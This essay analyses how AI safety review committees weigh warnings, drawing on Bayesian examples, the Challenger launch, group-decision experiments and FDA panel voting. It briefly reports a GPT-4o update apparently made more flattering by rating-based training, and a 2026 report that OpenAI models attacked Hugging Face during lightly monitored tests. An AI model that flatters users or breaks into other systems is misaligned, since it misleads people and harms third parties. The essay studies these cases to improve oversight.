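Suppose a company prepares 1,000 updates, and 100 of them (10%) have a hidden defect. Testers say that something feels off about 40 of the 100 defective updates and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so a defective update is four times as likely to draw a warning as a sound one. Of the 130 updates that draw a warning, 40 (about 31%) are defective. Most warnings are false alarms, but an update with a warning is about three times as likely to be defective as the average update.

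The company then tries those 130 updates on users. If users like 80% of both the defective and the sound updates, they like 32 defective updates and 72 sound ones. The share of defective updates among those they like is 31%, the same as before the trial. A favourable result is therefore no evidence that an update is free of the defect, however many people took part, and a committee that is reassured by it is making a mistake.

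A favourable trial can even be weak evidence of a defect. If users like 95% of the defective updates, because the defect flatters them, and 80% of the sound ones, the chance of a defect after a favourable trial rises to about 35%. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its user trials use the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery, such training would make a model more flattering, and the model would then score higher in the trial as a result.

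A pass is more informative when the test can detect the defect. If half of the defective updates and 90% of the sound ones pass, a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 31% to about 20%. So before a committee lets a good result outweigh a warning, it should ask how often a defective update would get the same result.

The factor of four is the weak point in this calculation. If testers complain about half of all sound updates and 60% of defective ones, a warning raises the chance of a defect only from 10% to about 12%, and a company could reasonably launch. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, which is too few to estimate how reliable its testers' impressions are. It also hasn't published how often their concerns proved unfounded.

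The number of testers who object also matters, provided they formed their opinions separately. Two independent warnings, each four times as likely when there is a defect, raise the chance of a defect to 64%. If the second tester felt uneasy only after hearing about it from the first, the chance stays close to 31%. OpenAI reports that "some" testers felt the behaviour was off, but not how many there were or whether they had talked to each other.

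### Why people underrate facts that contradict them

People tend to judge new facts partly by whether those facts fit an opinion they already hold. In 2003, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested how much harm this does when nobody leaves any facts out. Participants read some of the facts about several job candidates and chose one. Each then read the transcript of an invented discussion in which every fact came up. When the first set of facts had pointed to the wrong candidate, most participants still chose wrongly after reading the transcript. They had rated facts that supported their first choice as better information than facts that contradicted it, and the more they did so, the more they tended to stick with that choice.

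People can give a fact too little weight without being dishonest. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) explains that people may examine an unwelcome fact more closely than a welcome one, and so find more faults in it.

Faulmüller and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment without the invented discussion. Students chose the best of three candidates for a professorship from simple lists of facts.

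| How the students received the facts | Share who chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the facts on one list | 87% of 15 students |
| Three overlapping lists at once, with no first choice | 78% of 18 students |
| One misleading list, then a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% of 16 students |
| One list and a first choice each, then a discussion in threes | 7% of 15 groups |

The students in the second and third rows read the same three lists. The main difference was that those in the third row had committed to a candidate after reading only one of them, which seems to have cut the success rate from 78% to 25%. The researchers had also labelled that first list "Your information", which may have made the students more attached to it.

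Faulmüller and colleagues then calculated how groups of three would do if every member had all the facts and a 25% chance of judging them correctly. Under majority rule, 16% of groups would choose correctly. If one correct member could always persuade the other two, 58% would (1 − 0.75³). So even with full disclosure and an ideal discussion, about four groups in ten would choose wrongly. The samples behind these figures are small.

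People also weigh unwelcome facts less when they think others agree with them. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, asked 120 students to choose between two applicants for a travel agency job. After their first choice, the students received new facts that made the other applicant the better one. The researchers told some students that most of their group shared their preference, told others that nobody did, and told the rest nothing about the others' preferences.

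Only 22% of the students who thought they were in the majority finally chose the better applicant, compared with 56% of those who thought they were alone and 53% of those who heard nothing. Biased ratings of the new facts accounted for part of the difference. Some of the students who thought they were alone may also have followed the others. The students worked on paper and never held a discussion, so the percentages may not carry over to a meeting. But a reviewer who knows that four of five colleagues already favour release is in a similar position when a late warning arrives.

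Small errors of this kind add up. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance of a defect and then receives three independent warnings, each twice as likely if the defect exists as if it does not. His estimate should rise to 47%. If he treats each warning as only 1.3 times as likely, he will arrive at 20%, and he might still honestly say that he took all three into account.

It can be reasonable to be more suspicious of a surprising fact. If ten careful tests suggest that a model is safe and one engineer has heard second-hand that it isn't, the engineer may well be mistaken. The experiments don't test this, because the researchers supplied all the facts and the participants had no particular reason to doubt any of them. Committee members often do have reasons for doubt, but they should apply the same standard to a reassuring test by asking who ran it, on which version of the model, and what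 it would have missed.

### Who had to prove what before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, NASA managers held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The boosters had rubber seals called O-rings, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the seals and let hot gas escape. The forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.

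The participants later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which published much of their testimony. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had found soot "black just like coal" behind seals from the flight at 53°F. Someone objected that a flight at 75°F had also produced soot. Boisjoly answered that it had produced much less, but he could not quantify his concern when the others asked him to. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the seals sprang back.

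Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disagreed. He thought a second seal would hold if the first was slow to seal, and he objected to adding a temperature rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

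Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they felt nobody was listening. A senior Thiokol executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

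Lund later tried to explain his change of mind by saying that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his company had found the evidence on temperature inconclusive and "therefore" recommended a launch. The same inconclusive evidence would have led to a recommendation to wait if managers had been required to prove that the launch was safe, instead of engineers having to prove that it was dangerous.

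The burden of proof can thus have the same effect as discounting the facts, even when everyone weighs them correctly. Suppose all the participants had put the chance of disaster at 5%. The launch would have gone ahead under a rule to stop only if disaster was more than 90% likely, but not under a rule to launch only if disaster was less than 1% likely.

Neither standard of proof is right for every decision. By the rule p × H > D, if losing the shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as a delay, NASA should have waited at any risk above 0.1%. Requiring the engineers to prove danger would make sense only if a delay were nearly as bad as a disaster. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, also pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held even on the day of the launch.

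But nobody could have proved that the shuttle was safe either, and a strict demand for such proof would have grounded it permanently. Mulloy's concern about delay was also fair, since a general rule against launching below 53°F might have kept the shuttle on the ground until April. McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but he could not understand how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the boosters were supposed to withstand. The engineers had a much stronger case that 26°F was dangerously cold than that the limit should be exactly 53°F, but by recommending that limit they invited an argument about it.

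OpenAI's testers in 2025 bore a similar burden of proof, since the company asked whether their impressions were enough to stop a launch that all the other evidence favoured. OpenAI later proposed that developers document safety before continuing a major training run, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

### Whether managers simply overruled the engineers

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan changed her mind about the disaster after reading the original documents in the National Archives. She had begun her research expecting to confirm the usual story, that managers under schedule pressure overruled engineers who knew better.

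In a summary of her findings, Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, concludes that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. She makes several points against the usual story:

- Some engineers favoured the launch, but only those who opposed it were called to testify.
- All but two of the engineers agreed that Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers.
- The engineers who objected that night had repeatedly recommended flying in earlier years, despite damage to the seals.
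- Managers could have launched that afternoon, at a forecast 40 to 50°F, if they had believed that the morning was unsafe.

The testimony partly supports Vaughan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials explained at the time that the data "didn't hold together". Boisjoly insisted that nobody in the room had spoken in favour of launching, which seems to contradict Vaughan's first point. But he acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision. They may have favoured it that night and kept quiet.

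Vaughan attributes the decision largely to habits that had built up over years. When the seals first showed unexpected damage, engineers analysed it and judged it acceptable, partly because they believed a second seal would back up the first. They based each later decision to fly on the previous one, so they gradually accepted more damage without noticing how far their standard had shifted. She calls this the normalization of deviance. By 1985, they saw damage on every flight as confirmation that they understood the seals.

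NASA also required rigorous numerical analysis in launch decisions. Engineers could follow a hunch in the laboratory, but it did not count as an argument for or against a launch, so Boisjoly's observation of the soot carried little weight, however good his judgment was. The schedule left little time for the tests that could have produced better numbers. An organisation will nearly always proceed if it postpones a test and then treats the lack of data as a reason to go ahead.

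Vaughan's account is more worrying for an AI company than the usual story of reckless managers, whom a company could replace. She describes conscientious people who followed their organisation's rules and still gave a correct warning too little weight. But her account doesn't fully excuse NASA's managers, who could have asked what evidence would justify waiting and whether anyone could have collected it by the next morning.

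Late that night, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about the weather where ships were to recover the boosters. He did not mention Thiokol's warning or the argument over it, which he regarded as a matter for his own level that had been resolved. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident judged it highly unlikely that the officials with the final say would have launched if they had known all the facts.

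### Two employees' emails to OpenAI executives

On September 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during tests. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's republication of the report, says executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

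Despite the headline, the executives did answer the employees, but their reported answer concerned the schedule and not whether the monitoring was good enough. The published account does not show why. They may have thought the employees were exaggerating, which would mean they gave the concerns too little weight if the employees were right. Or they may have agreed about the danger and decided that the release date mattered more, which would be a choice about acceptable risk, and possibly a bad one.

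The evidence that the warnings existed is fairly strong, because the Times saw messages containing them. The evidence that no protocols followed is weaker, because it comes from employees who were not authorised to speak publicly, and the report names neither them nor the executives. Anonymity protects the employees from retaliation, but it makes it harder for readers to judge what they knew, such as whether they would have heard about a change in another team. It would help to have the exact dates, the full text of the replies and any record of whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the emails.

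OpenAI's public reply is little help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) includes a summary, labelled as AI-generated, in which the company claims to be committed to safety and to act promptly on reported issues. The summary mentions the reply alongside security flaws that outside researchers found, so the reply may not be about the two employees.

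Their concern now looks well founded, because OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring since the attack. But warning about poor monitoring is different from predicting that agents will break into another company. Better monitoring also might not have prevented the attack, because staff let the test continue after the June alert.

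## How membership, voting rules and speaking order change what is said

A company decides who sits on its safety review committee, how many objections stop a release, who speaks first and what goes on the record. Each of these choices can change what members are willing to tell each other. The evidence for this comes from game theory, laboratory experiments with groups, US drug regulation and the US central bank, but none of it comes from an AI company.

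### Who sits on the committee

An expert on a committee is more useful if the other members know what he is an expert in. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three students a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about a different suspect. Telling members privately that they would know more about one suspect did little. When the researchers told the whole group which member knew most about each suspect, the groups discussed more of the unshared clues and identified the culprit more often.

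A public role probably helps because the expert feels responsible for covering the subject, colleagues know whom to ask, and they more readily believe an odd fact from the person who is supposed to know about it. But the researchers had matched the roles exactly to the clues. In a company, the biology reviewer may be the one who heard about a strange coding test. A strict division of subjects might make that reviewer less likely to mention it, because they assume the coding expert already knows.

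Some members also want a particular outcome. A product manager who has promised customers a launch date can mislead a committee without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to present. Suppose a safe model passes each of five tests with probability 0.9 and a flawed one with probability 0.5. The manager reports three passes and doesn't mention the other two tests. Taken at face value, three passes are 5.8 times as likely from a safe model as from a flawed one (1.8³). But if the manager would have reported three passes whenever the model passed at least three of the five tests, the report is only about twice as likely from a safe model (0.991 against 0.5). A committee that began at even odds should believe the model safe with probability 0.66, not 0.85. The committee can protect itself by asking for a list of every test the team ran.

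Advisory panels at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide some evidence on how much a financial stake affects votes. The FDA asks these panels of outside experts about difficult drugs and medical devices, and publishes full transcripts of their meetings. It usually follows their recommendations but does not have to (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2024). In February 2005, one panel voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx, a painkiller its maker had withdrawn the year before, back on the market. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that ten of the 32 members turned out to have financial ties to drug companies.

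Across many meetings, the effect of members' financial ties on votes looks small. The head of the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024), a health advocacy group, told the FDA that his 2006 study had found a "small" relationship between some conflicts of interest and votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak link between financial ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite link under a broader definition.

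Excluding people with a stake may also deprive the committee of information. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA panel meetings, found that panels whose members had larger conflicts of interest covered a wider range of subjects. This is probably because the FDA makes exceptions for people with rare expertise. Panels with more varied professions, or whose members had met more often, also covered a wider range.

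These results should give an AI company little reassurance. FDA panellists are outsiders, and most have no tie to the company whose drug they are reviewing, whereas everyone on an internal committee works for the company that wants to release the model. A sensible compromise is for the product manager to give evidence and answer questions but not vote.

### How many objections should stop a release

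Suppose a committee has five members who judge a model independently. Each flags a real risk with probability 0.6, and flags a risk that isn't there with probability 0.1. The company can choose how many flags it takes to block the release.

| Flags needed to block | Real risks caught | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 68% | 1% |
| Five (everyone) | 8% | Almost none |

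The top row is calculated from the chance that nobody raises a flag, which is 0.4⁵ (about 1%) for a real risk and 0.9⁵ (59%) for a safe model.

The number of false alarms for each extra danger caught depends on how common dangerous models are. If 10 models in 100 are dangerous, requiring two flags instead of three catches about 2.3 more of them and blocks about 6.6 more safe models, or roughly three false alarms for each extra danger. Requiring one flag instead of two catches only 0.8 more and blocks almost 30 more safe models, or 38 false alarms for each extra danger. That could still be worth it if the danger is a catastrophe and a false alarm means a week's delay. For smaller harms, two flags would probably be the better rule.

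The calculation depends heavily on members judging independently of one another, and members who have all read the same report tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always think alike, every rule in the table catches 60% of real risks and blocks 10% of safe models, the same as a single reviewer. If they think alike half the time and judge independently otherwise, the one-flag rule catches 79% of real risks instead of 99%, and the majority rule blocks about 5% of safe models instead of 1%.

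Counting flags also ignores how sure each member is. The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. A member who is 76% sure gets a weight of 1.15, and one who is 51% sure gets 0.04, so one fairly confident reviewer should outweigh two who are nearly guessing. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020), in *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting*, found that groups of three students naturally did roughly this when they talked, although they weighted votes more equally than the formula does. The study had only seven groups, and their task was to guess whether a coin was biased. People judge their own confidence well on that task, but reviewers of a new kind of AI model may not.

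### When a veto makes it safe to hide a fact

So far this report has assumed that committee members are honest. But a member who thinks colleagues will misuse a fact has a reason to withhold it, and the voting rule affects how strong that reason is.

In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) work through a jury example that carries over easily to a release decision. Suppose now that Ana, Ben and Chloe have each seen one sign about the model, either reassuring or worrying, that the others cannot check. Ana and Ben are cautious and would release the model only if all three signs were reassuring. Chloe is bolder and would release it if at least one was. The committee needs all three votes to release the model.

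Chloe has seen a worrying sign. If Ana or Ben has also seen one, the two of them will block the release whatever Chloe reports. Her report can change the outcome only if both of them have seen reassuring signs, and in that case she wants to release. So her best option is to say she saw a reassuring sign too. All three then vote to release a model that Ana and Ben would have stopped if they had known what Chloe knew.

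The lie also carries no risk for Chloe, because she has a veto. If Ana and Ben both report worrying signs, she will agree that the model is dangerous, and she can still block it with her own vote even though she has misled her colleagues.

Under majority rule, Chloe loses that protection. Suppose each of her colleagues is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and she doesn't know which. If both are bold and have seen worrying signs, her false report could persuade them to outvote her and release a model she thinks is dangerous. Suppose also that signs are right 80% of the time, the model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and Chloe considers releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one equally bad. If she has seen a worrying sign, lying has a 4% chance of getting her a release she wants and a 13% chance of causing one she doesn't want, so she does better to be honest.

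Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove a more general version. Under a unanimity rule, members will reliably share everything only if they all know that they would then agree on the decision. Majority rule can sometimes support honesty without such agreement, but only when members are unsure of each other's leanings. If everyone already knows that Chloe is bold and the other two are cautious, neither rule guarantees honesty. Having members declare where they stand at the start of a meeting could therefore make the discussion less honest.

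If any one member can block a release, releasing requires unanimity. This rule caught 99% of real risks in the table, but because it requires unanimity, it also gives a bold member the least reason to pass on bad news.

How far this applies in practice depends mostly on whether colleagues can check a claim. Chloe's lie works because nobody else can see her sign. If the sign were a test log, Ana and Ben could refuse to vote for release until she produced it, so their vetoes would help reveal what it shows. Under majority rule, two bold members could approve the release without anyone ever showing the log. So unanimity might work better than majority rule when members can inspect the evidence, but worse when they are relying on impressions and hunches.

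The model also includes no penalty for lying, although a reviewer caught inventing a result could lose her job. But if Chloe's colleagues take silence to mean that she has nothing to report, she may only need to leave out the worrying sign to mislead them.

### Following the people who spoke first

Herding means following earlier speakers' statements or votes instead of one's own information. Even sensible and honest people can herd.

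Suppose five reviewers vote aloud in turn on a model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has a private sign that is right 70% of the time. The first two vote for release, and the third has a worrying sign. She reasons that the two votes probably reflect two reassuring signs, which outweigh her worrying one and make the model 70% likely to be safe, so she votes for release. The fourth reviewer knows she would have done so whatever her sign was, so he learns nothing from her vote. He is therefore in the same position she was, and votes for release whatever his own sign is, as does the fifth.

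The committee has now voted five to nil based on only two people's information. If the model is dangerous, there is a 9% chance that the first two reviewers have both seen misleading signs. The other three will then follow them, even if all three have seen evidence of the danger. If everyone had voted at once, those three would have outvoted the first two.

An expert who speaks first can also make a committee less accurate. Five members who are each independently right 65% of the time will reach the correct answer by majority vote about 76% of the time. If they all defer to an expert who is right 70% of the time, the committee will be right only 70% of the time. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, concluded from an experiment that hearing expert opinion can either help or harm a group's decisions.

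### What happened when drug panels began voting at once

A change in how FDA panels vote gave researchers an unusually good chance to study herding. Until the summer of 2007, panel members voted aloud one after another, often adding comments. The FDA feared that early votes were swaying later ones, so since then members have voted simultaneously, at first sometimes by raising hands and later with electronic buttons, and have explained their votes afterwards.

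In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) examined 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn, compared with 29% when they voted simultaneously.

Experts may agree because a drug is obviously good, so agreement alone doesn't prove herding. To separate the two, Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of how members vote. They used the simultaneous votes, in which members couldn't follow each other, to help estimate how accurate members' private judgments were and how much evidence members wanted before voting yes. They then used the exact order of the earlier, spoken votes to estimate how often members had followed their colleagues.

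They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. The second figure is lower because earlier votes often support what a member already thinks, or are too evenly split to change it. On a panel of eleven, 9% is about one vote, which will seldom reverse a majority but can easily make a divided panel look united. In their simulations of questions where both answers were initially equally likely, herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%.

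Temporary members, whom the FDA invites for particular meetings, were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% against 38%). The estimates all depend on the model being roughly right about how members think. Simultaneous voting also combined members' knowledge better in the simulations, especially when each member knew little, but this result too comes from the model and not from evidence of better decisions.

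*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for much of the same change, in which the new voting rule affected what people said hours before the vote. Members who know they will hear everyone's vote and reasons before casting their own can stay passive during the discussion, but members who must all vote at the same time need to find out beforehand what their colleagues know.

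To test this, the researchers measured how widely the words in each transcript were spread in meaning, as a rough indicator of how many subjects the panel discussed. The spread increased after 2007. Members also directed more of their questions to each other by name (9.9%, up from 8.0%), and speaking time became more equal. The researchers attribute a little over half of the fall in unanimity to the broader discussions. After they accounted for the broader discussions, the voting rule's effect was no longer statistically significant, but it was still nearly half its original size and could well be real.

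This suggests that an easy change to the end of a meeting might bring out more unshared information earlier on. But the measure doesn't show whether a subject was new to the other members. A panel could cover many subjects using only facts that everybody had read in the briefing papers. Harder cases may also have led to both broader discussion and more divided votes.

The same study is one of the few to look at whether decisions improved. Of the 70 drugs that panels recommended under the old rule and the FDA approved, six (8.6%) later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with five of 145 (3.4%) under the new rule. Among drugs that the FDA approved without a boxed warning, the agency's most serious kind of warning, the share that later received one was 33% under the old rule and 9% under the new.

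Other causes may explain some of this difference. Problems with the newer drugs had had less time to appear. When the researchers allowed for that, the fall in new boxed warnings remained, but the fall in withdrawals was not statistically significant. The FDA was also under heavy criticism after Vioxx and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time. It put a boxed warning on 53% of the newer drugs at approval, compared with 39% of the older ones, which left fewer warnings to add later. Either better panels or a more cautious agency could explain this, and because every panel changed its rule on the same day, there is no comparison group to show which. The study measures missed risks but not false alarms, because no one can count the good drugs that panels wrongly rejected.

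Urfalino and Costa point to another change in 2007. They read the transcripts of 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the old system and found that members often did not answer the question. In the Vioxx vote, four of the 17 members who voted yes attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. If these four had been counted separately, the vote would have been 13 in favour and 15 against. In a 2006 vote on whether the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis, the chair told one member that he could not vote yes for short-term use only, so he voted no. She counted four others as yes, although their answers were almost identical to the one she had refused.

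Some members adjusted their votes to match what they had heard. One changed from no to yes because his colleagues had already mentioned the caveat that bothered him. Another thought everyone's answer should be no, but said yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". A statistical model would probably classify both as herding, although the first may have kept his opinion and thought it was already on the record.

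Conditional votes changed the result of only one of the 38 votes, so they cannot explain most of the fall in unanimity. But in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), the published version of their study, Urfalino and Costa argue that people have underestimated the effect of ending spoken votes. A yes with conditions is often the most useful advice a member can give. A button vote can't record those conditions, so others learn of them only if the member mentions them in the discussion or the explanation afterwards.

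Some evidence also points against simple herding. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at one FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, under both kinds of voting. If later speakers simply followed earlier ones, they should be in the minority less often. However, the study left out unanimous votes, where herding would be most complete. Saab also studied FDA panels, in *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity*, and concluded that experts do want to conform, sometimes against their own information.

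The studies make a fairly strong case for voting simultaneously, but they differ in their explanations of why it helps, which affects what else a committee should do. Simultaneous voting is enough if members only copy each other's votes, but if they also copy opinions voiced during the discussion, the committee has to address that too. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2024), in *Group Decision Making with Balanced Procedures*, suggest calling for spoken votes from each side alternately, so that the count stays level until one side runs out of volunteers. A simpler approach is for members to share facts freely but keep their conclusions to themselves until the vote, perhaps by writing them down before the meeting.

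### Transcripts and reputations

A record of who said what can make committee members prepare better, but it can also make them more careful to avoid saying anything embarrassing. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found both effects in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, a study of the committee that sets US interest rates.

The Federal Reserve had long taped the committee's meetings to help write its minutes. In 1993, most members learned that the transcripts still existed, and the Fed agreed under pressure from Congress to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words. Hansen and colleagues used software to identify the subjects of each statement. They compared newer members with more experienced ones because they expected people still building a reputation to react more strongly.

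After the change, newer members covered more subjects and cited more numbers when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which members could prepare for. They took less part in the back-and-forth when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates. The researchers judge the overall effect to be positive, because colleagues took up more of what the newer members had raised. But this measures influence on the conversation, and nobody knows whether it led to better decisions on interest rates.

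A safety review committee also hears evidence and then argues about it, so a record might affect it similarly. But the most valuable remark in a safety review may be a half-formed doubt, and people hesitate to voice those when their words will be published. A lawsuit or a congressional inquiry could also make an AI company's records public in much less than five years.

Concern for reputation can affect a committee even without a transcript. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) considers members who want to make a good decision but also want outsiders to think they are well informed. Well-informed people tend to agree because they all know the truth, so if two experts disagree in public, at least one of them must be wrong.

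Suppose that half of all experts are always right and the other half guess between two answers. An outsider who sees two experts agree should raise the chance that each is the always-right kind from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it drops to 33%. Both experts, including the one who is right, therefore look more reliable if they settle their disagreement in private and give the same answer in public.

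Visser and Swank also find that concern for reputation makes an unexpected decision more attractive, since outsiders assume that only well-informed people would depart from the obvious choice. This could push a committee towards blocking a release that everyone expects, and so towards false alarms, or towards approving a release that everyone expects to be delayed. The argument is weaker when outsiders soon learn whether the committee was right, as they may after a bad release, and stronger when the company holds a model back, because they may never find out.

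### When the committee only advises

When a committee only advises, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does, its voting rule determines what the executive hears, and a bare majority recommendation can leave out a lot of information. For example, suppose the five reviewers from the table are assessing models, one in ten of which is dangerous.

| Members who flag a risk | Majority recommendation | Chance that the model is dangerous |
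|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release | 0.2% |
| 1 | Release | 2.5% |
| 2 | Release | 26% |
| 3 | Block | 83% |

An advisory committee should pass on the number of flags and the reasons for them, because an executive who hears only "release" cannot tell a risk of one in 500 from a risk of one in four. It has less need to settle on one answer than a deciding committee does, since someone else will make the decision. According to Urfalino and Costa, the Institute of Medicine considered a proposal in 1992 for FDA panels to vote on a scale, for example from one to nine, but rejected it as "too novel and formalistic" and preferred a plain yes or no. The FDA wanted unambiguous advice, and an executive with a launch date may want the same, but votes on a scale would have given the agency more information.

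Herding does more damage when the person in charge trusts unanimity. The FDA followed 97.4% of its panels' unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of their majority ones, though the unanimous cases may have been easier. An executive who treats a 5–0 vote as five separate judgments will be far too confident if three members were following the other two, or if the members agreed in private to present a single position. An executive can ask members to vote at the same time, and should avoid giving an opinion before they do.

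Making the committee advisory also changes the incentive to hide facts. Without a veto, a bold member who conceals a worrying sign can no longer be sure of stopping the release if other bad news emerges, which favours honesty. But members now have to persuade the chief executive, and Visser and Swank show that members have reason to distort what they know when their preferences differ a lot from those of the person with the decisive vote. Cautious members who think the chief executive is too eager to launch may exaggerate the dangers and leave out reassuring facts. A chief executive who suspects this will discount their warnings, including the accurate ones. Attaching the logs and test results to the recommendation would help, because the chief executive could then check the claims instead of guessing at members' motives.

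The executives who receive a committee's advice may also choose its members, as they do at OpenAI. The FDA's temporary members herded more, which is a reason to keep members longer, although a visiting expert at a single meeting is quite different from an employee on a one-year term. An employee whose reappointment depends on an executive may have more reason to agree with that executive than any FDA panellist had to agree with a colleague.

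## Written submissions before the meeting

A company can also ask for written facts or judgments to be given to the committee before its members talk, which is called pre-submission. It could easily ask for both on one form, but early facts tend to help the discussion, while early judgments tend to harm it. For example, "Two people got past the safeguards with the same trick" is a fact, while "We should release the model" and "The model has an 80% chance of being safe" are judgments.

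### Three votes or ten facts

The day before the meeting, the chair could ask Ana, Ben and Chloe, the reviewers in the earlier hidden profile, for either their votes or the facts they know. All three would vote for release, but their facts would include six worrying ones, two from each reviewer, as well as the four reassuring ones they all know.

Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't help much. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone sees the evidence. Each reassuring fact is twice as likely if the model is safe, each worrying fact is twice as likely if it is dangerous, and the facts are independent. Each reviewer has four reassuring facts and two worrying ones, which give odds of 2⁴ to 2², or 4 to 1, in favour of safety. All three therefore report an 80% chance that the model is safe, and the average is also 80%. But all ten facts together, four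 reassuring and six worrying, give odds of 2⁴ to 2⁶, or a 20% chance that it is safe.

The chair could work out the correct odds from the three estimates only if she knew exactly which evidence the reviewers had in common. The shared facts alone give odds of 16 to 1, so she could infer that each reviewer's private facts divided the odds by four. Dividing 16 by four three times gives 1 to 4, which is correct. But by the time she had found out which evidence was shared, she would probably have the facts themselves.

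Early votes do more damage if they also decide what the committee discusses. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has used early scores this way. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) reports that NIH panels skipped applications that scored in the lower half unless a member wanted to discuss them, so about half of all applications were never discussed. That is a sensible way to get through 7,500 applications in one round. But a safety review committee with a similar rule would skip the discussion after three votes for release, and none of the three reviewers would have any reason to object.

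### Speaking time and reading time

One argument for pre-submission is that reviewers don't have to compete for speaking time. Six people can write at once, each with their notes in front of them, but only one can speak at a time. Suppose a reviewer mentions each fact with probability 0.3 in a meeting but would include it in a written list with probability 0.8. Ana's chance of learning enough of her colleagues' worrying facts to change her mind then rises from 8% to 82%, if she reads the lists.

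Experiments with typed discussion partly support this. *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making* (Dennis, 1996) compared groups whose members spoke to one another with groups whose members typed comments in software called a group support system. Each member had different information about the decision. The groups using the software exchanged about 50% more of it, which was enough for all of them to identify the best option. *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research* (Fjermestad, 2004) reviewed many such studies and concluded that the software makes participation more equal, although groups that met face to face needed less time and reached more consensus. People in these experiments usually typed during the discussion rather than before it, so the evidence for written submissions before a meeting is indirect.

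In Dennis's experiment, only one of the groups using the software chose the best option. He suggests that members may have been unable to fit the new information into what they already knew, or may have noticed typed comments less than spoken ones. The comments were also anonymous, which may have made them less credible. Anonymity would protect the engineer with the odd coding test, but it might also give the committee a reason to ignore the submission. The chair could reduce this problem by checking who wrote the submission and telling members only that it came from someone who ran the test.

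In a later experiment, Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor (1997) found in *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making* that groups with a clear majority and minority exchanged more information and made better decisions when they used the software, because the minority could overcome the majority's influence. Groups with no majority preference also exchanged more information when they used it, but they made worse decisions. Writing mainly helps a group discuss information, but Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, based on 25 years of hidden profile research, that a group also has to improve how it processes information.

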